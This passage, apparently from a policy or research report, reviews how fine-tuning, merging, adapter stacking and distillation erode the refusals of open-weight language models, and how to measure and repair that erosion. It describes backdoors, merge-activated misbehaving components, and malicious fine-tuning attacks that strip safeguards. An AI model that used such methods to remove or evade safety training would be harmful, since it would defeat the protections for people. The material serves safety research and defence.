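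Deeper refusals prevented most of the loss of safety, and the model learned the new tasks just as well. General helpfulness fell slightly, from a 51.8% win rate against a reference model to 49.5%. The protection was much weaker against deliberately harmful data. These results come from a single 2023 model, so a developer would need to repeat the test on its own model.

Methods for deepening refusals have improved since. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppresses unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply. This makes it harder to trick a model by starting its answer for it, but doesn't show that the refusals survive fine-tuning.

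The choice of safety data may help too. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* built several versions of a chat model with different safety examples. After fine-tuning, the versions whose safety examples least resembled the fine-tuning data were up to 10.33 points less harmful. However, the developer of an open-weight model can't know what everyone will train it on. The paper also recommends keeping safety data confidential, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the developer's work.

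### What the modifier can do during training

The easiest remedy in the table to apply is the gentle start, or warm-up, which many training tools already offer as a setting. The modifier raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, so that the large early corrections do less damage. This cut harmful replies from 23.4% to 3.8% after training on conversation summaries, with no loss of summary quality. It gave no protection against training on explicitly harmful examples, which most modifiers don't use.

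Constraining the openings goes further. Qi and colleagues multiply the usual training signal for each token by

$$w_t = 2\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\left[\log \pi_{\text{original}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that each model gives to the training token $y_t$, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta_t$ sets how strict the constraint is. At the start the two models agree and $w_t = 1$, so training proceeds normally. Suppose the new model now gives a token ten times the probability that the original does. With $\beta_t = 2$, the value for the second to fifth tokens, the signal falls to about 2% of normal. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, the value for tokens after the fifth, it stays at about 89%. The model can therefore learn the task but can't move far from its original openings.

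On harmless data, this added little to the effect of warm-up and lowered the maths score from 41.7% to 37.4%. Without warm-up, it left harmful replies at 23.1% for conversation summaries. Someone modifying a model with ordinary data might reasonably try warm-up first.

Modifiers can also mix examples of proper refusals into their data. Qi and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca. Adding 250 safety examples cut harmful replies from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 cut them to 22.1%, both still above the original model's 5.5%. Choosing the task data more carefully is another option, but the model may learn less. In the medical test, *SAFE-DRIFT* limited the side effects but lost some accuracy.

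Another method, SafeLoRA, limits the direction in which an adapter can move the weights. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains that SafeLoRA compares the chat model with its base version to find the changes that safety training made, then adjusts any part of the adapter that departs too far from them. The method therefore works only if the developer has also published the base version.

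### Repair after training

The simplest repair is to move the fine-tuned weights part of the way back. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, average the original and fine-tuned models:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$, for example, the merged model keeps 60% of every change that fine-tuning made. The method needs no safety data and no further training, and anyone who has fine-tuned an open-weight model already has both sets of weights. Farn and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one that did best on the task.

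Medical fine-tuning raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rate of harmful replies on AdvBench from 0% to 30.06%. Merging cut the rate to 0.32% and raised the medical score very slightly. On HEx-PHI, the set of 330 harmful requests from the founding experiment, merging cut the rate from 38.85% to 4.06%. Merging helped Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct much less. After fine-tuning for reasoning, its HEx-PHI rate fell from 17.88% to 12.32%, still above the original 9.09%, and after medical fine-tuning it fell only from 12.42% to 11.11%. More elaborate averaging methods left Llama's medical version above 23% on HEx-PHI.

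In *Lost in Refusal*, keeping only a quarter of the harmless fine-tune still left the rate of unsafe Korean replies 4 points above the original model's, which is another reason to measure the result. None of this applies to merging with a stranger's model, which may have lost its own refusals.

More selective repairs can work when the loss is larger. Seth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 medical consultations, and its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A layer-by-layer merge took 4.3 seconds and raised the rate to 72.0%, with no loss of medical knowledge. But a careless repair can be worse than none. In a separate run, a cruder patch at full strength reduced the refusal rate to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%.

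The options differ widely in how well they work. Training on code lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate by 64.5 points, from 78.1% to 13.6%. A quick patch raised it to 68.0%, redoing the fine-tune with a constraint gave 89.0%, and training the finished model against harmful answers gave 99.1%. The last two rates exceed the original model's, so a modifier should check that such a model hasn't also started refusing harmless requests. Many methods also fail to carry over from one model family to another. Seven of the constrained training methods that Seth and colleagues tried barely improved on having no defence.

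Han and Takahashi's safety patch has similar side effects. On fine-tunes of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered the score for answering harmless requests by 7.6 and general ability by 2.5. On the small Llama models, another patch, SafetyLock, raised safety by 5.8 points but lowered the harmless-request score by 13.8.

### Where the duty should lie

Seth and colleagues argue that whoever fine-tuned the model is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage. The evidence supports them, since the damage depends on the particular combination of model and data, and only the modifier has both. The modifier can also redo the training, which the developer can't, and the quickest repairs take seconds. The modifier should therefore have a duty to test the model again after fine-tuning, both inside and outside the new domain. If the modifier has published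 no results, the deployer has to run the tests before deploying the model.

The developer is still responsible, because many modifiers are hobbyists who will never run a refusal test, and their models will have only the protection the developer built in. The developer should deepen refusals as far as it can and measure how often the model still refuses after fine-tuning on several ordinary datasets. It should also publish the base version, a recommended training recipe that includes warm-up, and the refusal test itself, so that modifiers can compare their results with the original's. It can't honestly promise that refusals will survive harmless fine-tuning in general.

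## Merging models and stacking adapters

Merging a fine-tune back into its own original can restore refusals, but merging it with a stranger's model can weaken them.

### Adding up differences

Most merging methods use the same arithmetic as Darwin-27B-Opus, with any number of models. Each model adds a share $\lambda_i$ of its difference from a common ancestor $\theta_0$:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

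When the shares $\lambda_i$ sum to 1, the result is a weighted average of the models. Stacked adapters follow the same pattern. Each adapter contributes a low-rank update $B_iA_i$ to a layer $W$, so that

$$W' = W + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i A_i$$

Some tools instead combine the thin matrices separately, which gives a different model because the product $(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2)$ includes two untrained updates, $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$.

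Suppose a weight is 0.400 in a base model, and safety training moved it to 0.418 in the chat model. Someone else trained the base model on maths, without any safety training, and moved the weight to 0.404. Averaging the chat and maths models gives

$$0.400 + 0.5 \times 0.018 + 0.5 \times 0.004 = 0.411$$

The change from safety training has shrunk from 0.018 to 0.009. It would be 0.0036 in an equal average of five models if only one were safety-trained. But if the maths model descends from the chat model, the modifier can use the chat model as $\theta_0$, which keeps the safety change at full strength unless the maths model's difference from the chat model offsets it.

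Halving every weight change doesn't necessarily halve the effect, because each layer works on the previous layer's output. For example, two successive layers might each multiply a refusal signal by 1 in the base model and by 3 in the chat model, so the chat model multiplies it by 9 in total. An average of the two models multiplies the signal by 2 in each layer, or 4 in total, which is less than the halfway value of 5. Adapters can combine in the same way. An adapter that changes only the first layer raises the total from 1 to 3, and so does one that changes only the second. Adding their separate effects would give a total of 5, but loading both adapters gives 9. Real layers are more complicated, so the combined effect can be larger or smaller than the sum.

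*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured this kind of dilution by merging the chat versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their respective base models, in proportions from 10% to 90%. As the base model's share grew, the merges scored as less safe on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, until their scores levelled off near those of the base models. Scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed. The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. That doesn't quite follow, since a merge might follow instructions better than the base model while refusing less often than the chat model.

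### One unsafe parent

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud et al., 2024) showed that merging a single misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe. To prevent this, Hammoud and colleagues generated safety examples and used them to choose the merging weights separately for each merge.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the problem more systematically in *When Skills Meet Safety*. They merged each of three chat models with a harmless maths adapter and, separately, with a public version whose refusals someone had removed. They used four methods and five weights, which gave 120 merged models. The table covers some of the models merged by task arithmetic, the plain formula above, and shows the percentage of 50 harmful requests that each one answered.

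| Chat model | Partner | Unmerged | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.6 | Weight 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 24 | 24 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Uncensored | 24 | 30 | 52 | 66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 20 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Uncensored | 20 | 24 | 30 | 42 |
| Mistral-7B | Maths | 50 | 54 | 64 | 58 |
| Mistral-7B | Uncensored | 50 | 52 | 58 | 68 |

For Qwen and Llama, the effect on safety depended on what they were merged with. The apparent improvement with the maths adapter is mostly an artefact of how the automatic judges scored copyright requests. For Mistral, which was already weakly aligned, the harmless adapter damaged safety about as much as the uncensored model did. The merging method made little difference. On a larger set of 400 requests, results from the four methods differed by at most 3.5 percentage points.

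These results are for plainly worded requests. When Ma, Shi and colleagues tried six public jailbreak templates on each request, the Qwen maths merges answered 66% to 76% and the Llama ones 22% to 24%. Merging does not account for all of this. With the templates, Gemma-2-9B answered 64% of the time before merging and 60% afterwards, so a tester needs to run the same attack on the unmerged model too.

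Merging ordinary models can also be harmless. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged five task-specific models in all ten possible pairs and found that the merged models complied, on average, with almost none of the harmful requests in AdvBench. This result is reassuring about plain requests to well-aligned models, but it doesn't cover less well-aligned parent models such as Mistral.

### Unrelated changes can still collide

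Two fine-tunes can affect each other's behaviour even when they change the weights in nearly unrelated directions. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) found an example in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. They trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade how harmful medical prompts are and another to refuse harmful prompts. The two weight changes were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011.

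The grading model was right 77% of the time. After an equal merge with the refusing model, its accuracy was at most 12.9% under any of four merging methods, below the 25% expected from guessing among four grades. But the merged models still refused 81% to 85% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 88% before merging.

The refusal training had changed each layer four to five times as much as the grading training, so it had far more effect on an "equal" merge. But this difference doesn't fully explain the low accuracy. When Choudhary and colleagues trained both models on the same number of examples, three of the four methods still left accuracy at 10.5% or below. The fourth raised it to 20% but cut refusals to 29.2%. This is one pair of very small models, so it shows that such a collapse can happen, not how often it does. A developer whose model relies on fine judgements about harm should test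 those separately, since a refusal test would have missed this loss.

### Merging methods that protect safety

Several newer methods try to keep the safety training intact. In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate which weights matter most for safety, maths and code, then leave out changes to weights that are important for more than one of these. They merged Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a maths model, a code model or both. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of HarmBench requests that each merge answered, and the last gives its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school maths.

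| Method | With maths | With code | With both | GSM8K, with both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task arithmetic | 26.5 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 13.1 |
| TIES (drops small and conflicting changes) | 35.8 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 53.0 |
| Model Stock (averages, then moves back towards the base) | 36.0 | 17.3 | 23.3 | 52.9 |
| LED-Merging | 21.0 | 14.8 | 20.8 | 52.4 |

The unmerged Llama answered 21.5% of the harmful requests, so LED-Merging preserved its refusals on this test. But the unmerged Llama scored 81.1% on GSM8K, and no merge that included the maths model scored above 60%. All of those merges would fail a requirement to keep 90% of the unmerged model's score. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar trade-off, in which removing unwanted behaviour aggressively often harms fluency and task performance, while cautious merging may leave the safety problem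 in place.

The results for Mistral-7B are more worrying because merging produced a model less safe than either parent, though nobody had designed the parents to do this. The chat model answered 54.8% of the harmful requests and the maths model 46.0%, but the model made by merging them with TIES answered 62.0%. LED-Merging cut the figure to 16.0%, but its maths accuracy was close to the chat model's and well below the maths model's.

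The merging method mattered much more in the tests by Ma, Liu and colleagues than in those by Ma, Shi and colleagues, probably because they used a different $\theta_0$. Ma, Shi and colleagues added a partner model's weight difference to a finished chat model. Ma, Liu and colleagues started from the base model, so each method also scaled or trimmed the weight difference that came from safety training.

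A modifier can also merge a task adapter with an adapter trained on safety examples. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) does this only in layers where the task adapter's changes depart from the direction of the original safety training. Training Llama-3.1-8B on maths raised its rate of unsafe replies on a test called DirectHarm from 11.3% to 28.3%. The selective merge lowered it to 8.8% and kept the gain in maths. Across two tasks, three of the four models were safer than their originals after merging, while Llama-2-7B remained somewhat less safe, with rates of 7.5% and 8.1% compared with 5.0% for the original. Like SafeLoRA, the method usually relies on the published base version.

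Screening a stranger's model by its weights is much less dependable. Ma, Shi and colleagues measured how much of a partner's change lay in the directions associated with refusal. That share was about 99% for the uncensored models in the table and 0.1% for ordinary skills. Removing those directions cut the Qwen merge's rate of harmful answers from 46% to 18%. But another model that had been uncensored by further training also measured 0.1%. Merging it raised Qwen's rate from 20% to 47%, and removing the directions lowered it only to 45%. A low share therefore isn't evidence that a partner is safe.

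### Adapters that are harmless alone

There is good evidence that interference between ordinary adapters makes a model less useful, but only weak evidence that it makes a model less safe. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) added four public adapters, for maths, code, general language tasks and medicine, to Llama-3.1-8B. At full weight, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 70.7% to 60.3%, and the share of programming problems solved fell from 62.8% to 44.5%. Halving the weights restored GSM8K accuracy to 70.5%, but the share of programming problems solved rose only to 56.1%. Some of the adapters reduced performance on their own, so interference doesn't explain the whole loss. The researchers didn't measure refusals.

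They also found that many public adapters don't match their labels. Of 80 chosen at random, only 7.5% passed two checks: that the adapter was made for exactly the stated base model, and that it changed the weights more than trivially. In one experiment, an adapter made for Llama-3 rather than Llama-3.1 accounted for nearly all of a 12-point difference in the GSM8K loss. These checks are worth running before any merge, but as Aharon and colleagues point out, an adapter can pass both and still contain a backdoor.

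The evidence on safety is mostly indirect. The Mistral results show that a harmless adapter can weaken a poorly aligned model, and that a merge can be worse than both its parents. The results for the ten pairs in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* suggest the opposite. These results don't establish how often stacking harmless adapters accidentally makes a model lose refusals, so a developer has no failure rate to put in a specification.

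### Why nobody can test every combination

Twenty adapters make

$$\binom{20}{2} = \frac{20 \times 19}{2} = 190$$

pairs, which a developer could test. But each adapter can be either in or out of a stack, so there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ subsets. Leaving out the empty one and the twenty single adapters still leaves 1,048,555 combinations. At one minute each, testing them would take about two years. If each adapter can also have any of five weights, the number of possible settings rises to $6^{20}$, or about 3.7 quadrillion. And twenty is a small number for a popular model.

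Testing only pairs of adapters isn't enough, because three adapters can interact in a way that no two of them do. Researchers who study merging test a sample of the possible combinations. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) started with twelve fine-tunes of each model and tested 15 random subsets of each size. There are 924 ways to choose six models from twelve, so 15 subsets cover under 2% of the merges of that size and can easily miss a rare bad combination.

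### What a specification can say instead

A developer can narrow the claim until the tests bear some relation to it. The table lists what it should fix.

| Item | What to state | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common ancestor | The exact release used as $\theta_0$ | Starting from the base model can dilute the safety training |
| Method | A named method, with its settings and any data used for tuning | The same parents can give very different results |
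| Weights | A minimum and maximum for each partner, and for the total | More of an unsafe partner usually means more harmful answers |
| Partners | How many, what they descend from, and what safety test each must pass | One unsafe partner can spoil the merge |
| Final test | The harmfulness and usefulness tests that the finished combination must pass | Results for the parts don't settle the result for the whole |

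The weight range means little unless the specification also names the merging method. Hitit and colleagues used a scaling factor of 1.0 for task arithmetic and 0.1 for TIES, which also divides the sum by the number of models. Equal weights don't imply equal influence either, since the maths adapter that Aharon and colleagues used changed the model about ten times as much as any of the other three. The range should also exclude negative weights, which subtract what a partner model or adapter learned. Negative weights can occur in innocent use. An automatic search in the same study gave the maths adapter a weight of −0.5.

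The partner class needs to be just as precise. "Any Llama-2 model" would be too broad, since *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites a merge of CodeLlama with Llama-2-Chat that performed badly even though both descend from Llama 2. Labels and weight screens can both mislead, so the specification should require a behavioural test of each partner.

A claim, with invented numbers, might read, "We merged this release with one or two of its own fine-tunes, using task arithmetic with the release as the common ancestor and weights between 0 and 0.5. Each fine-tune answered fewer than 10% of the listed harmful requests on its own. We tested 60 such merges, chosen at random from a stated pool. Among those that were still useful, the most harmful answered 14% of the requests. Anyone who makes another merge must test it before relying on this result."

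The last sentence of that claim is essential because someone can publish a component designed to behave well when tested alone and misbehave only after other people combine or compress it. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) demonstrates this for merged language models, and *LoRango* (2026) demonstrates it for pairs of image adapters. A good test result from the developer or from each adapter's author therefore can't show that the finished product is safe. Casper and colleagues add that long supply chains make it easier for a single party to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to determine who is accountable.

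Whoever makes the final combination has to test it, however legal liability is assigned. If that person then compresses the merged model, they should test it after compression. When a deployer's software loads adapters on request, no finished file exists for anyone upstream to test, so the deployer should allow only combinations that it has tested, at the weights it tested.

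## Distillation into another model

Fine-tuned, merged and compressed models all contain the released weights in some form, so they can retain some of the developer's safety training. A distilled student may contain none of those weights. It has its own pretraining and perhaps its own refusal training, and it learns from the teacher only through the teacher's outputs.

In the most common form of distillation, someone collects questions, has the teacher answer them and fine-tunes the student on the answers. If none of the questions is harmful, the answers contain no refusals for the student to learn from. The student also keeps any dangerous knowledge from its own pretraining, even if the teacher's developer carefully filtered the teacher's data.

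A second form trains the student to match the teacher's probability for every possible next token, which conveys much more than the finished text. Anyone with the teacher's weights can read those probabilities in full. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) planted a hidden refusal, set off by a trigger, in teachers and found that it passed weakly through text but substantially more through probabilities.

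### What the DeepSeek-R1 students saw

In January 2025, DeepSeek released six models distilled from its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the 804,745 examples these models were trained on. The token shares below come from multiplying the number of examples by their average length.

| Type of example | Examples | Average tokens | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
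| Maths | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49.1% | 55.9% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26.2% | 36.4% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22.1% | 5.9% |

The students' training data has no safety category. Any refusals are probably among the general examples, which include writing, factual questions, translation and role-play, and which partly reuse the training data of an earlier DeepSeek model. If 1% of the general examples were refusals (an invented rate), the students would have been trained on about 1,800 refusals, or 0.2% of their examples and at most about 0.06% of their tokens.

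The students' reasoning examples also came from an intermediate version of R1, so they couldn't reflect the reinforcement learning for harmlessness that DeepSeek did afterwards. That training used 12,000 questions and a scoring model trained on 106,000 prompts with labelled responses. DeepSeek kept only correct answers to the reasoning questions, which would have excluded refusals.

Five of the six students started from base models, and the sixth, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, started from a chat model. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), which studied two of the six, found no documented safety training for either. Distillation also could not transfer the filter on DeepSeek's own service, which cut R1's unsafe replies from 25.2% to 8.5% on the company's internal test.

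### How safe the students turned out to be

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested all six students on a Chinese safety benchmark. One part has multiple-choice questions about risky content, and the other has risky questions that a model should decline. In each cell, the first percentage is for the chat version of the starting model and the second is for the R1 student.

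| Starting model | Recognises risky content | Refuses risky questions | Gives harmful replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.5 / 54.4 | 59.0 / 59.0 | 15.8 / 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 70.0 / 66.5 | 64.2 / 60.5 | 7.1 / 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.2 / 76.5 | 60.7 / 59.4 | 3.7 / 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.6 / 81.9 | 63.9 / 59.4 | 0.0 / 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.7 / 82.1 | 63.7 / 62.9 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
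| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.4 / 82.6 | 52.5 / 55.1 | 6.9 / 3.5 |

Zhang, Lei and colleagues conclude that distillation generally harmed safety, because four of the six students got worse at recognising risky content. But four of the six also gave fewer harmful replies. The comparison is also flawed because five of the students started from base models and never had the chat version's training to lose. Only the last row compares the same model before and after distillation. In that row, recognition fell, refusals rose slightly and harmful replies halved. The five students that started from base models refused nearly as often as the chat versions, so they must have learned to refuse, perhaps from the general examples.

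Other tests were less favourable. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a distilled R1 model less safe than the original in all its safety tests, and called for further safety training after distillation. Zhang, Lei and colleagues applied such training to the whole R1 series, using about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with worked reasoning. The refusal rate rose by about 18 points, with no notable loss of reasoning ability.

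### Students that already refuse

Distillation can weaken the refusals of a student that starts as a chat model, even when the training instructions are harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger chat models into smaller ones from the same developers, using about 15,000 harmless instructions. The Llama student's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench rose from 12.2% to 39.8%, and the Qwen student's from 17.7% to 30.8%. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, the Gemma student's rate rose from 16.0% to 51.4%.

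Fine-tuning alone causes some of this loss of safety. Training Gemma on the same instructions without a teacher raised its SORRY-Bench rate to 53.2%. But training Llama without a teacher raised its HarmBench rate only to 22.5%, so the teacher's probabilities seem to have weakened Llama's safety further.

The losses were smaller when the training text left out the chat template, the special markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate then rose only to 19.2%, but the model also gained much less from the training. In Llama and Gemma, the template raised harmful answers by 1.2 to 2.3 points when used for the student alone and by 4.1 to 35.3 points when used for both models. Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the template on the student's side, but these figures suggest that using it for both models matters more.

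The effect also varies between kinds of safety, so a single safety score for a student model would hide these differences. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled reasoning models agreed with stereotypes in 10.5% of cases under harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for ordinary chat models. But in one privacy attack, the distilled models leaked information 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the chat models.

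Distillation meant to teach safety can make a model less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used a strong teacher to try to make students safer in many languages, but jailbreaks then succeeded more often. Cleaning the training data reduced this effect and made two models safer than before distillation, though their reasoning still got worse. *ThinkSafe* (2026) had more success with safety data from Qwen3-8B, which made an R1 student 25.3% safer but also weakened its reasoning.

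### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can acquire a teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the rest. The student then says "cat" more often than before fine-tuning when asked for its favourite animal.

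The effect is most reliable when teacher and student start from the same model, and a simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change $\Delta$, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small weight changes. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is proportional to $J^\top J\Delta$. The part of that step in the teacher's direction is

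$$\Delta^\top J^\top J \Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The first step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

The effect is fragile in practice. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. With a LoRA adapter of rank 32 (the rank sets the adapter's size), the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The share was 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512. Across the animals they tried, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. With no system prompt, the rank-32 student named a wolf 12.9% of the time.

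A more worrying result doesn't depend on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. Both versions and the unmodified model then answered the same science and general reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers and trained student models from several developers on them. They then tested the students on business decisions and measured how often each one avoided an option that risked harming people.

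| Student | Taught by harm-accepting version | Taught by unmodified model | Taught by harm-avoiding version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Much of the signal was in about 2% of the tokens, where the two teachers would have chosen different words. Leaving those tokens out of training narrowed the gap between Granite's two extreme students from 23.5 points to 9.5, and the gap between Qwen's from 27.7 to 19.6. Rewriting the answers with another model did not remove the gap. Further preference training made the students more cautious, but those taught by the harm-accepting version were still less cautious than those taught by the unmodified model.

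This finding has limits. Tang and Yen deliberately gave the teachers opposite dispositions, and teachers built from a Mistral model had a weaker effect that almost vanished in Granite. They also trained their students with adapters, so full fine-tuning might behave differently. The teachers did not consistently affect whether students refused harmful requests, so a refusal test would miss the change. A search of the training data for harmful content would also miss it.

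### Distillation that makes unlearning last

Lee, Foote and colleagues (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025) found that distillation can also fail to pass on unwanted abilities. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and used standard unlearning methods to suppress its Korean. A few steps of fine-tuning on Korean text brought the ability back. They then distilled the unlearned model into a randomly initialized student with the same architecture. The student learned Korean far more slowly than the unlearned model had relearned it, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen any Korean. Tests with arithmetic gave similar results.

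A control experiment shows that the starting weights affect how quickly a distilled model relearns a removed capability. Lee and colleagues trained the original bilingual model to copy the outputs of a model that had never learned Korean, until the two behaved almost identically. The bilingual model still relearned Korean quickly, but a randomly initialised model trained on the same outputs didn't.

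Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model partway and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the original weights). More damage made the unlearning harder to reverse but took longer to repair. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing power and labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

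The evidence is weaker for dangerous knowledge. On Gemma-2-2B, with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise, the method slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cyber knowledge but lowered the general knowledge score by 4.88%. Other methods achieved a similar trade-off between the two. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as its original training. A developer that already distils its smaller models from a larger one could unlearn before distilling with little extra compute. For a flagship model, the safeguard would require 60% of the compute needed to train from scratch, which is a lot.

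These results are compatible with subliminal learning. The cat-loving teacher's preference is active while it writes the numbers and leaves faint traces in them, which affect the student because it started from the same weights. The unlearned teacher no longer shows its Korean, and a randomly initialised student has none to recover. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) similarly found that students didn't pick up most of the examples that only the teacher had memorised. But students can pick up knowledge that the teacher still uses. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* trained teachers on GPQA, a test of advanced science, and every student's score on it improved, even when the student was trained only on numbers.

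The benefit therefore depends on the developer controlling both models. If someone else distils an unlearned model into Llama, the student keeps whatever Llama had already learned.

### What a developer can ask for

Distillation between companies is ordinary practice. Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch, but Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that the final training phase used data from existing open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot could not have tested Inkling in advance because it didn't exist yet. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) offers Inkling's weights for others to fine-tune and build on, so anything Inkling picked up from those open models could pass to later models.

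A developer shouldn't promise that student models distilled from its model will be safe. Whoever trains a student chooses the starting model, the prompts and any later training, and each of these can determine whether the student is safe. The developer also can't promise that its model will produce safe training data, because someone can remove the model's refusals before using it as a teacher.

It can still make safe distillation easier. It could publish a set of harmful requests with its model's own refusals, for others to mix into their training data. It could also distil the release into two or three popular small models and report what happened. Such a report might read, "We trained these two chat models on 50,000 of our model's answers to ordinary questions. Harmful answers rose from 8% to 21% in one and from 12% to 15% in the other. Adding 2,000 of our refusals kept both below 10%."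 (The numbers are invented.)

Labels are the most useful thing to ask for, whether or not a licence can compel them. Tang and Yen's results suggest that harmful traits can be invisible in the training data, so the teacher's identity is the best clue. That information is currently patchy. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* states that the company "generates and uses synthetic data", which is not enough by itself to trace a problem to Kimi K2.5.

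A useful label lists the student's starting model, the kinds of questions used and the exact version of the teacher. "Distilled from DeepSeek-R1" is too vague, because most of the R1 students' training examples came from a version that hadn't yet had its final safety training. The student's developer should also compare the finished model with its starting model on both refusals and decisions that put people at risk.

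## Deliberate removal of safeguards and what resists it

Most of the modifiers described so far weaken safeguards by accident. Others do it on purpose, trying many methods and settings until one works.

Some safeguards are harder to defeat than others. An attacker only has to suppress a refusal to get past it, but if the model lacks the knowledge, the attacker has to supply it through training or in the prompt. Current defences do badly at protecting refusals and rather better at keeping knowledge out.

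### How 21 models fared under attack

Hossain and colleagues used TamperBench to attack 21 open-weight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had published with defences built in. For each model and each type of fine-tuning, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings, with up to 1,024 training steps. It kept the most harmful result among those that lost no more than 10% of the original MMLU-Pro score.

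Every model scored above 0.74 out of 1 for harmfulness after its worst attack. The undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The table shows the average result for each of the six types of malicious fine-tuning.

| Type of fine-tuning | What the model learns | Mean harmfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competing objectives | To comply when a request sets another goal against safety | 0.84 |
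| Harmful, all weights | To answer harmful requests | 0.82 |
| Harmful, LoRA | The same, through an adapter | 0.81 |
| Backdoor | To comply when a trigger is present | 0.79 |
| Multilingual | To answer harmful requests, from examples in another language | 0.76 |
| Style modulation | To comply when a request asks for a certain style | 0.76 |

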